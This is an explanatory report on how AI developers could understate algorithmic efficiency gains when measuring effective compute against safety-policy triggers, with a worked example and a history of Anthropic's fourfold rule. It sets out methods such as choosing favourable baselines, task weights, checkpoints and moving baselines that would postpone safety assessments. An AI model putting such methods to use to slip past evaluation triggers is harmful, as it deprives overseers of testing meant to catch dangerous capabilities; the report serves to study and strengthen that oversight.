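# How AI developers could understate efficiency gains when they measure their own compute thresholds

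## What effective compute is and why a developer might understate it

Effective compute measures how far one AI model has advanced over an earlier one. It combines the computation a developer uses for training with the improvements in method that let the same computation produce a better model. Some AI companies promise in their safety policies to run full safety tests once a new model's effective compute exceeds that of the last tested model by a set multiple. The company measures effective compute itself, and part of the measurement is an estimate that competent people could make in several ways. A company that wanted to avoid or postpone the tests would therefore have some room to choose a method that gives a low number.

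### Counting operations and estimating efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. They cite an estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

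The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given performance. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on one standard image-recognition test every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Better methods include better training data as well as new algorithms in the narrow sense. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes much of the recent gain to better data and a smaller part to new algorithms.

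Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods that are three times as efficient. The new model's effective compute is 2 × 3 = 6 times its predecessor's. With the old methods, the developer would have needed six times the predecessor's training compute to get a model this good.

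Unlike the 3, the 2 comes from records of which chips ran and for how long. Pistillo and colleagues say one advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before a run and others can verify it afterwards. People disagree about which operations to include in the total. An earlier post, which Epoch AI published jointly with writers from Google DeepMind, lists several that common counting rules leave out, including the compute behind a large "teacher" model when a developer trains a smaller model to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early language model of this kind, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute budget. Still, if two auditors have the same records and agree on a counting rule, they should reach nearly the same total.

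The developer has to estimate the factor of 3, which is how many times the new model's compute the old method would have needed to match its performance. Developers don't want to measure this directly, because the run would take three times as much compute as the new model did and yield a model no better than the one they already have. Instead, the developer can train a series of small models with the old method and fit a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. The developer then extends the curve until it reaches the new model's performance. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines effective compute similarly in a footnote. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute.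 In the same footnote, Anthropic calls the method an open research question and reserves the right to replace the metric.

The baseline is the model or training method that the new one is compared with, and the measured gain can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method trained with compute C/f(C) matches the old method trained with C. If f were constant, changing the baseline would multiply every effective compute measurement by the same number, so the relative growth from one model to the next would stay the same. The paper's experiments suggest that f is not constant for some innovations. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at a modest level of performance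 and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

The same models can show different rates of efficiency growth depending on the baseline. In a sequence of ever larger Transformers, all with the same modern refinement (a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each piece of text), the efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens with size. The gain over a plain Transformer stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

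The contrast between 63% and zero is an extreme case, because a developer in 2026 is unlikely to choose an LSTM as its baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these growth rates from very small models. But the more recent baseline gives the lower rate, and a sensible engineer would be more likely to pick that baseline.

Other measurement choices also change the effective compute figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to view algorithmic progress, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in capability at fixed compute. An analyst can also measure improvements one at a time and multiply the gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, this method predicted a gain of 21.7 times, while testing the same changes together showed a gain of 7.9 times. The lower figure is better here because the improvements overlap. The result also depends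 on which tasks define "performance". Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, so its figure would depend on the weights chosen.

### What a trigger does and what crossing it costs

A trigger is the measured value at which an obligation begins. Pistillo and colleagues describe a compute threshold as a filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is instead a described level of ability, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

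The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had increased at least fourfold since the last fully tested model. If the assessment could not show that the model was well short of every capability threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed one and apply stronger safeguards. If the increase was less than fourfold and no other condition was met, the policy required no further testing. The main effect of understating the increase is therefore that the comprehensive assessment is not done.

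The first burden is the time an assessment takes. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and the decision within about a month of reaching the trigger. The work is laborious because researchers have to test versions of the model without its safety training, since that training might hide an ability, and give them the tools and tuning that a realistic attacker could manage. The findings go to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy, and then to the board if those two decide to release the model.

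If the assessment leads to stronger safeguards, the developer must also spend more on security. Anthropic expected its next security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A developer that cannot meet the standard in time faces delay. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would first try interim measures. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It would also pause training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until the security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to withdraw or delete a model.

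OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of what a developer might lose by crossing an effective-compute threshold, although OpenAI was responding to a capability threshold and a security incident, not an effective-compute trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring, mandatory for the most capable training runs, uses roughly 20% extra compute.

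The burden of disclosure is harder to estimate. In later versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports and aims to have credible outside parties review them. It redacts sensitive details, such as its training methods. This is understandable, since a full account of how a developer achieved a threefold efficiency gain would help rivals reproduce it. But the redactions also remove much of the information a reader would need to check the threefold figure.

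All of this hurts a developer more when competitors are close. Heim and Pilz point out that where models compete head to head, as they might in trading or law, a small lead in performance can bring outsized rewards, and a month's delay can erase that lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI has explicitly allowed for this pressure and may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not rise.

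The trigger alone brings only the testing and the reporting. The heavier costs arrive if the tests go badly. A developer that is confident in its model would save perhaps a month by understating the increase, which seems a poor return on the risk of being caught. One that fears the result would save far more, and that is the developer whose model most needs testing. (Developers also have reasons to advertise large gains, to investors for example.)

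### Falsification, selective choice and honest error

Understatement means reporting a smaller increase than a neutral measurer would. Imagine a policy with a trigger at four.

A team that measures a fivefold increase in effective compute but writes down a 3.5-fold increase is falsifying the result. This tends to leave evidence in the original calculation, the training records and the memories of the people who saw them.

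Suppose the team runs the calculation against two defensible baselines and gets 5 and 3.5. If it reports only the 3.5 and describes the method accurately, everything in the report is true, but readers never learn about the 5. This is selective choice among defensible methods, and it doesn't require calculating both results. A team that knows which way each choice tends to push the result can choose a method that gives a low one before measuring anything.

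In the last case, the team gets 3.5 without considering the trigger, because it fitted the scaling law badly or failed to draw out everything the model could do. Such honest errors do happen. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists its own lapses during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It also did not design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

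Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In the online discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team said that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better technique. Both statements may well be right. These lapses concerned tests of dangerous abilities, not effective compute, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, which is evidence that they were honest errors. But readers outside the company had no data to judge how large the shortfall was.

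The same difficulty is worse for effective compute. A reader can't tell a selective 3.5 from a mistaken one, because the difference lies in what the team knew and in what it calculated but left out. Nor can an outsider easily show that the true figure must have been higher. Epoch AI's post on software progress collects published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training, the main training run, and their error bars range from about 1.1 times to 300 times. The post's best guess for all training is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If a developer also doubled its training compute over the year, that interval would put the rise in effective compute between 4 and 100 times. A developer should be able to estimate the gain for its own models much more precisely, since it knows exactly what compute it used and can run controlled experiments. An outsider usually has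 to work from the public range, which gives some support to most figures a company might report.

If one company's results kept landing just under the trigger, chance would become a weak explanation, and the pattern might reveal that the company was choosing its methods selectively. But a developer trains few leading models and publishes even fewer measurements of them. Honest mistakes also tend to make results too low, because weak elicitation always lowers a model's score. Analysts who check a result of 4.2 three times but accept a result of 3.8 at the first attempt are in a grey area. Their figures will lean low even though they haven't lied or chosen a method to suit themselves. A reported increase just below a trigger is therefore a reason to ask how the developer calculated it, but it doesn't justify an accusation on its own.

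### Where the obligations stand in late 2026

Effective-compute triggers have appeared in voluntary company policies, and those policies change often. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its 2025 policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

The main statutes count raw operations. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency still matters under these laws because, as methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold catches less than it used to. Pistillo and colleagues note that the European Commission can amend the threshold to account for algorithmic improvements.

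The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Several states have passed their own laws. Tam, in *United States*, an overview by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a California law in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. If so, a trigger that a company writes into its published framework could gain some legal weight even though no legislature chose it.

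Proposals since October have based their thresholds on raw compute and company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on an Anthropic framework that would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed cutoff because of the costs for smaller developers. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any federal effort was still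 unclear and that the states might move faster.

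## One model measured several ways: a worked example

This example uses an invented developer, and all the numbers about it and its models are illustrative. The developer's policy requires a comprehensive assessment once effective compute has grown fourfold since the last fully tested model, the same multiple as in Anthropic's 2025 policy. It has just trained a new model with twice the training compute of that earlier one. The new model reaches the trigger if its methods are at least twice as efficient as the old ones, so the outcome depends on how the developer measures efficiency.

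### From prediction error to a multiple of compute

The most direct method compares the two models' prediction error, a measure of how badly each one guesses the next piece of text in passages it has not seen. The scaling law that the developer fits to small runs of the predecessor's method has the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the error and C the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fit also supplies a constant, A, and the exponent α, which determines how fast the error falls as compute grows.

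Let R stand for the part of the error above E. The predecessor used compute C0 and ended with R0 = A·C0^(−α). The new model ended with a smaller value, R1. Its effective compute is K times the predecessor's if the old method would have needed K times C0 to reach R1, that is, if R1 = A·(K·C0)^(−α). Dividing the equation for R0 by the equation for R1 cancels A and C0 and leaves R0/R1 = K^α. Therefore

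K = (R0/R1)^(1/α)

Suppose R0 is 0.40 and R1 is 0.368, an improvement of 8%. For these same two models, an exponent of 0.05 gives K = 5.3, well over the trigger. An exponent of 0.06 gives 4.01, just enough to require the assessment, and 0.07 gives 3.3. K is this sensitive to the exponent because the formula raises the ratio of errors to the power 1/α, which is nearly 17 when α is 0.06. For the same reason, measuring R1 as 0.369 instead of 0.368 lowers K from 4.01 to 3.84.

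Within one set of runs, a developer can estimate α quite precisely. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents with 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±0.001. Even that precision wouldn't settle the invented case, since an α of 0.059 gives K = 4.1 and an α of 0.061 gives 3.9. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from other sources, such as how well the researchers tuned the runs and which text they used. Their Transformers had an exponent of 0.093. They cite one earlier study that found values between 0.092 and 0.106, and another that found 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into pieces.

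The developer can't choose E and α independently, because the fit estimates them together and changing one shifts the other. Suppose the predecessor's total error is 2.00 and the developer puts E at 1.60, which gives the R0 of 0.40 used above. An analyst who lowers E to 1.55 but keeps α at 0.05 gets K = 4.4 instead of 5.3. But with a lower E, the error above E falls more slowly in proportion, so the same small runs imply a lower exponent. If the analyst adjusts α to keep the slope of the curve at the predecessor unchanged, α drops to 0.044 and K returns to 5.3. An unusual value of E is therefore less worrying than one that somebody changed without refitting the curve. When Gundlach and colleagues refitted their curves with values of E from 1.6 to 2.2, their totals changed much less than when they changed the exponents.

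### Tasks, post-training and checkpoints

If the policy defines effective compute by performance on tasks, the developer needs a curve for each task, and each curve gives its own K. Say K is 5.3 on coding and 2.9 on science. These are multiples, so the natural average is a geometric one, which raises each figure to the power of its weight. Weighting coding at 60% and science at 40% gives 5.3^0.6 × 2.9^0.4 = 4.16. Equal weights give 3.92. The result crosses the trigger when coding's weight passes about 53%. (An ordinary average with equal weights gives 4.1, so the kind of average matters as well.)

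A developer could defend either weighting. If most of its customers use the models for programming, 60/40 is reasonable. A developer worried about biological weapons would have a good safety reason to put more weight on science, but in this case that would lower the figure enough that the developer would avoid the assessment.

Real measurements also depend on the test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At their largest scale, the NeoX recipe scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe, although its prediction error was lower. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark scores. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, also did worse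 than an older collection of web pages, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect coding benchmarks would have given very different numbers.

Post-training can change the result further, since it can add a lot of capability with few operations. Suppose it was worth a doubling of training compute for the predecessor and a tripling for the new model. Comparing the finished models gives the 4.16 above. If the developer compares both models without post-training, the result falls by a factor of 1.5, to 2.8. That is a fair measure of progress in pre-training, but it leaves out part of what the finished model can do. Comparing the new model without post-training to the finished predecessor would give 1.4, but that comparison has no reasonable defense.

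The real gap may be much larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift from conventional to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A developer that made this shift and measured only pre-training would omit a gain more than twice the size of the trigger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that none of the published estimates of pre-training progress fully captures post-training, and that outsiders lack the compute data to work out a trend. The developer has that data for its own models, so it can't cite the same limitation.

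The developer also has to decide which version of the model to measure. Suppose it measures a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from four-fifths of the way through the run, when the model has used 1.6 times the predecessor's compute. R1 at that point is 0.373, so K is 3.2 with α at 0.06, compared with 4.0 for the finished model. Measuring early is sensible if it gives the safety team time to prepare, but the developer understates K if it applies the 3.2 to the model it releases. The choice of baseline version also affects the result. If the developer kept improving the predecessor after testing it, and raised its effective compute by a factor of 1.3, then using the latest version as the baseline instead of the tested one lowers K from 4.0 to 3.1.

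Analysts can get different efficiency gains from the same training runs, depending on whether they compare fitted curves or individual runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later refinements. The fitted curves gave an efficiency gain of 1.33, while the individual runs gave 2.7. When they compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the fitted curves gave 7.9 and the individual runs gave 5.9. Neither method always gives the lower figure, so a developer would have to try both, or know its models well, to exploit the difference.

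### Small steps from a moving baseline

Suppose the developer releases three more models, each with 1.9 times the effective compute of the one before. The third then has about 6.9 times (1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9) the effective compute of the model that preceded all three. If the baseline is always the preceding model, the developer reports 1.9 three times. Each report is accurate and none triggers the assessment, so the developer could continue this way indefinitely.

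If the baseline is the last fully tested model, the three figures are 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9, and the third model triggers the assessment. The developer still tests later than the policy seems to intend, at 6.9 instead of 4, because it released no model between those two points. A company doesn't need to plan any of this, because customers like frequent updates and a company that ships them will tend to take small steps.

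### How long an understatement delays the test

Suppose true effective compute grows g-fold a year, and the developer always reports the true increase divided by u. After t years the true increase is g^t and the reported one is g^t/u. With a trigger of M, a neutral measurer would find that the developer reaches it when g^t = M, which happens at t = ln M / ln g. The developer's own figure reaches it only when g^t = M·u, at t = (ln M + ln u) / ln g. Subtracting one from the other gives

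delay = ln u / ln g years

The delay does not depend on the size of the trigger. If the developer understates the efficiency gain by a factor of 2, the delay is 3.8 months when effective compute grows ninefold a year (g = 9) and 2.3 months when it grows 35-fold (g = 35). Effective compute would grow ninefold in a year if training compute and efficiency each tripled, and 35-fold if training compute rose 3.5 times and efficiency tenfold.

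Faster progress shortens the delay, but whatever g is, the developer runs the late test on a model with u times the effective compute that the policy intended. The delay also recurs, because each full test sets a new baseline. With a fourfold trigger and g at 9, a neutral measurer would call for an assessment every 7.6 months, and a developer that always understates by half would run one every 11.4 months. Over three years, the developer would run three assessments instead of four.

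The formula assumes that models improve continuously, but improvements come in jumps, with each release. An understatement therefore often either changes nothing or postpones the assessment until the next model. With a release every six months, the delay might be zero or six months. The formula also doesn't cover the chain of 1.9-fold steps, where the shortfall grows with each release and the delay has no limit.

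### Experiments on scale and baseline

So far the example has used the same efficiency gain at every scale. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, the developer's small measurement runs will give too low a figure.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with size. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (weights) and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. As compute increased, the error fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

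They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the improvements that help equally at all scales multiply it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360. In a 2024 study of published language models, Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000.

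Epoch AI's main objection is that the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The result does depend heavily on the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that better tuning might improve the LSTM, since researchers have had far more practice at scaling Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is more confident. Its appendix calls the usual model, in which one multiplier applies at every scale, misspecified, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. The measured part of Gundlach and colleagues' result is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but much weaker evidence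 for the size of that advantage in a leading model.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods on nanoGPT, a small public version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They calculated the efficiency gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final error by the number the variant took to reach the same error.

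They classed three refinements as useful at any scale: a way of steadying the numbers inside the network, a way of encoding word order, and a faster implementation of the network's central calculation. Together these gave a 3.48-fold efficiency gain on the smaller model but 1.80-fold on the larger one. The invented developer would calculate a 7.0-fold rise in effective compute if it used the first figure as its efficiency factor, and a 3.6-fold rise if it used the second. This gain shrinks as models get larger, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows, so a developer can't assume that small runs always understate efficiency gains.

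The gains from two other methods, both of which simplify the central calculation, rose instead, from 0.67 and 0.52 on the smaller model to 0.93 and 0.96 on the larger. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that such methods become worthwhile at scale. The evidence is weak, because two neighbouring sizes are too few to establish a trend and full training of the standard model would take about 600,000 steps. The gains on the larger model are also odd, because both methods ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, and the paper's own formula should then give gains of at least 1.

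Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Tom Davidson questions whether large-scale effects are so hard to find. Davidson argues that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs now take place at the true frontier. Josephson, who worked on the nanoGPT study, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which methods improve with scale. If Josephson is right, a leading developer would usually have some idea whether its small runs understate a gain, so it would be harder to excuse such an error as ignorance.

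A modest effect is enough to matter near a trigger. Suppose the old method's exponent is 0.060 and the new method's is 0.063. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of about this proportion between their modern and older Transformers, 0.093 against 0.089, and called the two nearly identical. If the hypothetical developer's new method doubles efficiency at full scale, the developer would measure a gain of only 1.44 times in runs with a thousandth of the compute. Training compute also doubles, so the combined increase would come out as 2.9 times instead of 4.0.

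### Estimates of yearly progress

An outsider checking the developer's figure would have to use public estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which vary widely and are of very different kinds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay near the bottom of the range, argues that changes to the core training method have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and its proper tuning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

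| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core training methods since 2018, without the Transformer or better data | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, 2019–2025, in small models | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large models | about 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8× |
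| Amodei | His guess for 2025 | about 4× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training; one writer's best guess | about 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. The lowest leaves out data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains. Over the six years, data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives 44, but the combined improvement Patel and Han measured directly, a factor of 1.57 a year, compounds to only about 15. The improvements overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

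Other differences come from the statistics. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues assumed every developer had equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods use less data because they need less, the analysis will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time. Ho and colleagues fitted a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, which suggests that they overstated the rate of progress around ninefold. A rate nine times lower would turn a 2.8-fold yearly gain into one of about 12%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and the bias could also run the other way. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year looked like 93% when developers with better methods used less data, and 16.5% when they used more.

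The essay also disputes Amodei's figure. A fourfold gain each year for seven years would compound to 16,000-fold, which its author finds unbelievable. He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements as algorithmic ones, but admits he has no experience training language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that many earlier gains grew with compute, which is at least weak evidence that the historical pace is a poor guide to the future.

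## Company triggers at two, four and six times effective compute, 2023 to 2026

Three leading AI developers put effective-compute triggers in their safety policies. Anthropic set its trigger at four times in September 2023, OpenAI at two times in December 2023, and Google DeepMind at six times in May 2024. All three had abandoned these multiples by the end of February 2026. Anthropic kept its trigger longest and explained it in most detail, so most of the evidence on how such a rule works comes from Anthropic.

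### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divided testing into two stages, a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. In the preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through the comprehensive assessment. A model met that description if it had at least four times the earlier model's effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other post-training improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided otherwise.

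Anthropic's performance-based definition of effective compute applies to a pretrained model before post-training, and the company planned to track the figure during pre-training. The policy gives coding and science as examples of what the weighted mix of datasets would cover, but does not list the datasets or their weights. Anthropic also left itself free to replace the metric.

The six-month condition covered gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and tools, which this definition left out. Anthropic had no metric for those gains, so it used elapsed time as a proxy. Elapsed time is a crude measure, but a developer would find it much harder to understate than an efficiency gain.

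The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on a comprehensive assessment. The policy is vaguer about the preliminary assessment, where an understated effective-compute figure would have its effect. It doesn't require anyone in particular to approve that figure, and it calls for a written report with internal review only after a comprehensive assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer also made judgment calls on what the policy meant. Employees could report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but that review would focus on whether the company had followed its procedures rather than on substantive outcomes.

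The policy also used effective compute to determine which training runs Anthropic had to pause. Anthropic promised to pause training of comparable or stronger models until a model's security was in place, and a footnote defined "comparable or greater" as 1x or more in effective compute. Suppose a training run had reached 1.2 times the effective compute of the model that needed the security. Anthropic would have to pause the run, but if it understated the figure by a factor of 1.5, it would record 0.8 and carry on training. This could have benefited the company more than an understatement at the fourfold trigger, because it would have avoided a halted training run rather than about a month of testing.

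### How the calendar limited an understatement

When progress is steady, the six-month condition would usually have triggered an assessment before the fourfold condition did. Anthropic estimated in the policy that from 2018 to 2024 the training compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency added a further 2.8-fold. Together these give growth of about 11.8-fold a year, excluding post-training gains. At that rate effective compute takes 6.7 months to rise fourfold. A developer that always reported half the true increase would not report a fourfold rise for 10.1 months, but this would not delay the assessment, which would already have been due at six months.

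The fourfold condition mattered more when progress came in jumps. If a developer finished a much larger model two months after its last comprehensive assessment, only the fourfold condition could require a new one. The developer could put that assessment off for up to four months by understating the increase in effective compute.

The original 2023 policy was stricter. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic compared it with the October 2024 version. Anthropic had first promised to evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold jump in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training". The later rule no longer mentioned mid-training jumps, although Anthropic still planned to track effective compute during pre-training.

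The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the capability threshold. Suppose a model passes its tests with exactly that buffer. When its effective compute has risen fourfold and the next tests are due, it is still a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the threshold. If the developer understates the increase by a factor of more than 1.5, the model can cross the threshold before the next tests. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could not predict such margins with confidence. Without a known buffer, nobody can calculate how much understatement the schedule could tolerate.

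### Late evaluations and the move to six months

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the calendar interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough and improving their methods. Anthropic said that the teams behind the round that finished three days late had used the extra time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work.

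The company missed a deadline by three days and then doubled it, which might make a sceptic suspicious. However, a three-day delay gains a developer almost nothing, and the extra time could well have made the results more accurate, since weak elicitation is itself a cause of understatement. One commenter on the critic's post suggested that the old wording was to blame, because it seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the previous one. That is awkward for a team that doesn't know how long a round will take.

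The critic thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous. He would then want developers to test the final model before release. He acknowledged that testing just before a release delays it and gives the company a reason to rush.

His main complaint about the new schedule was that Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" without saying how often. Suppose it does one every two months, and one falls five and a half months after the last comprehensive assessment. The model passes that check because six months have not gone by. Anthropic would then begin the comprehensive assessment at the next check, at seven and a half months, and would still have kept to its wording.

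A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the policy replied that he didn't understand the objection, because he read the policy as already promising an assessment at least every six months. The critic agreed that this was surely the intention, and said he minded the vague wording mostly because it made Anthropic's commitments hard to compare with other companies'. The exchange suggests careless drafting, since somebody who had planned to use the gap would be unlikely to deny so readily that it existed. But version 2.2, seven months later, still had the same wording.

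### Two models below the trigger

Anthropic has publicly applied the fourfold trigger at least twice. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it stated that the model did not reach the trigger relative to Claude 3 Opus. In August 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold nor the six-month condition relative to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic still ran safety tests on both models.

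Both conclusions are plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about three and a half months after Claude 3 Opus, and Opus 4.1 about two and a half months after Opus 4. At 11.8-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise about 2.1-fold in the first period and 1.7-fold in the second. This check is rough because it applies an industry average to individual models and uses release dates instead of training dates. An outsider who learns only that a model was below the trigger can't tell whether the increase was 1.7-fold or 3.9-fold. The voluntary tests are some evidence that Anthropic didn't understate the increases, because a developer that did so to avoid testing would have little reason to test the model anyway.

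### What replaced Anthropic's rule

Anthropic had begun to rely less on thresholds before it rewrote the policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. In February 2026 it explained that it made this promise because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it liked.

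Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and removed the fourfold trigger. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement: capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the ambiguity, it said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. None of the three reasons concerns how effective compute is measured. The trigger was meant to determine when to run a comprehensive assessment, and it became less useful once even that assessment could not settle how high the risk was.

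Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models Anthropic has publicly released by a given date, however little they have improved, and some models it uses only internally. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable".

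The new schedule partly answers the complaint about "routinely", because it sets a fixed maximum interval between reports. It still leaves gaps. The cut-off date for a report can fall 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after the cut-off could wait about seven months to appear in a Risk Report, if Anthropic judges that it is not significantly more capable. (The policy expects system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, to keep appearing in the meantime.)

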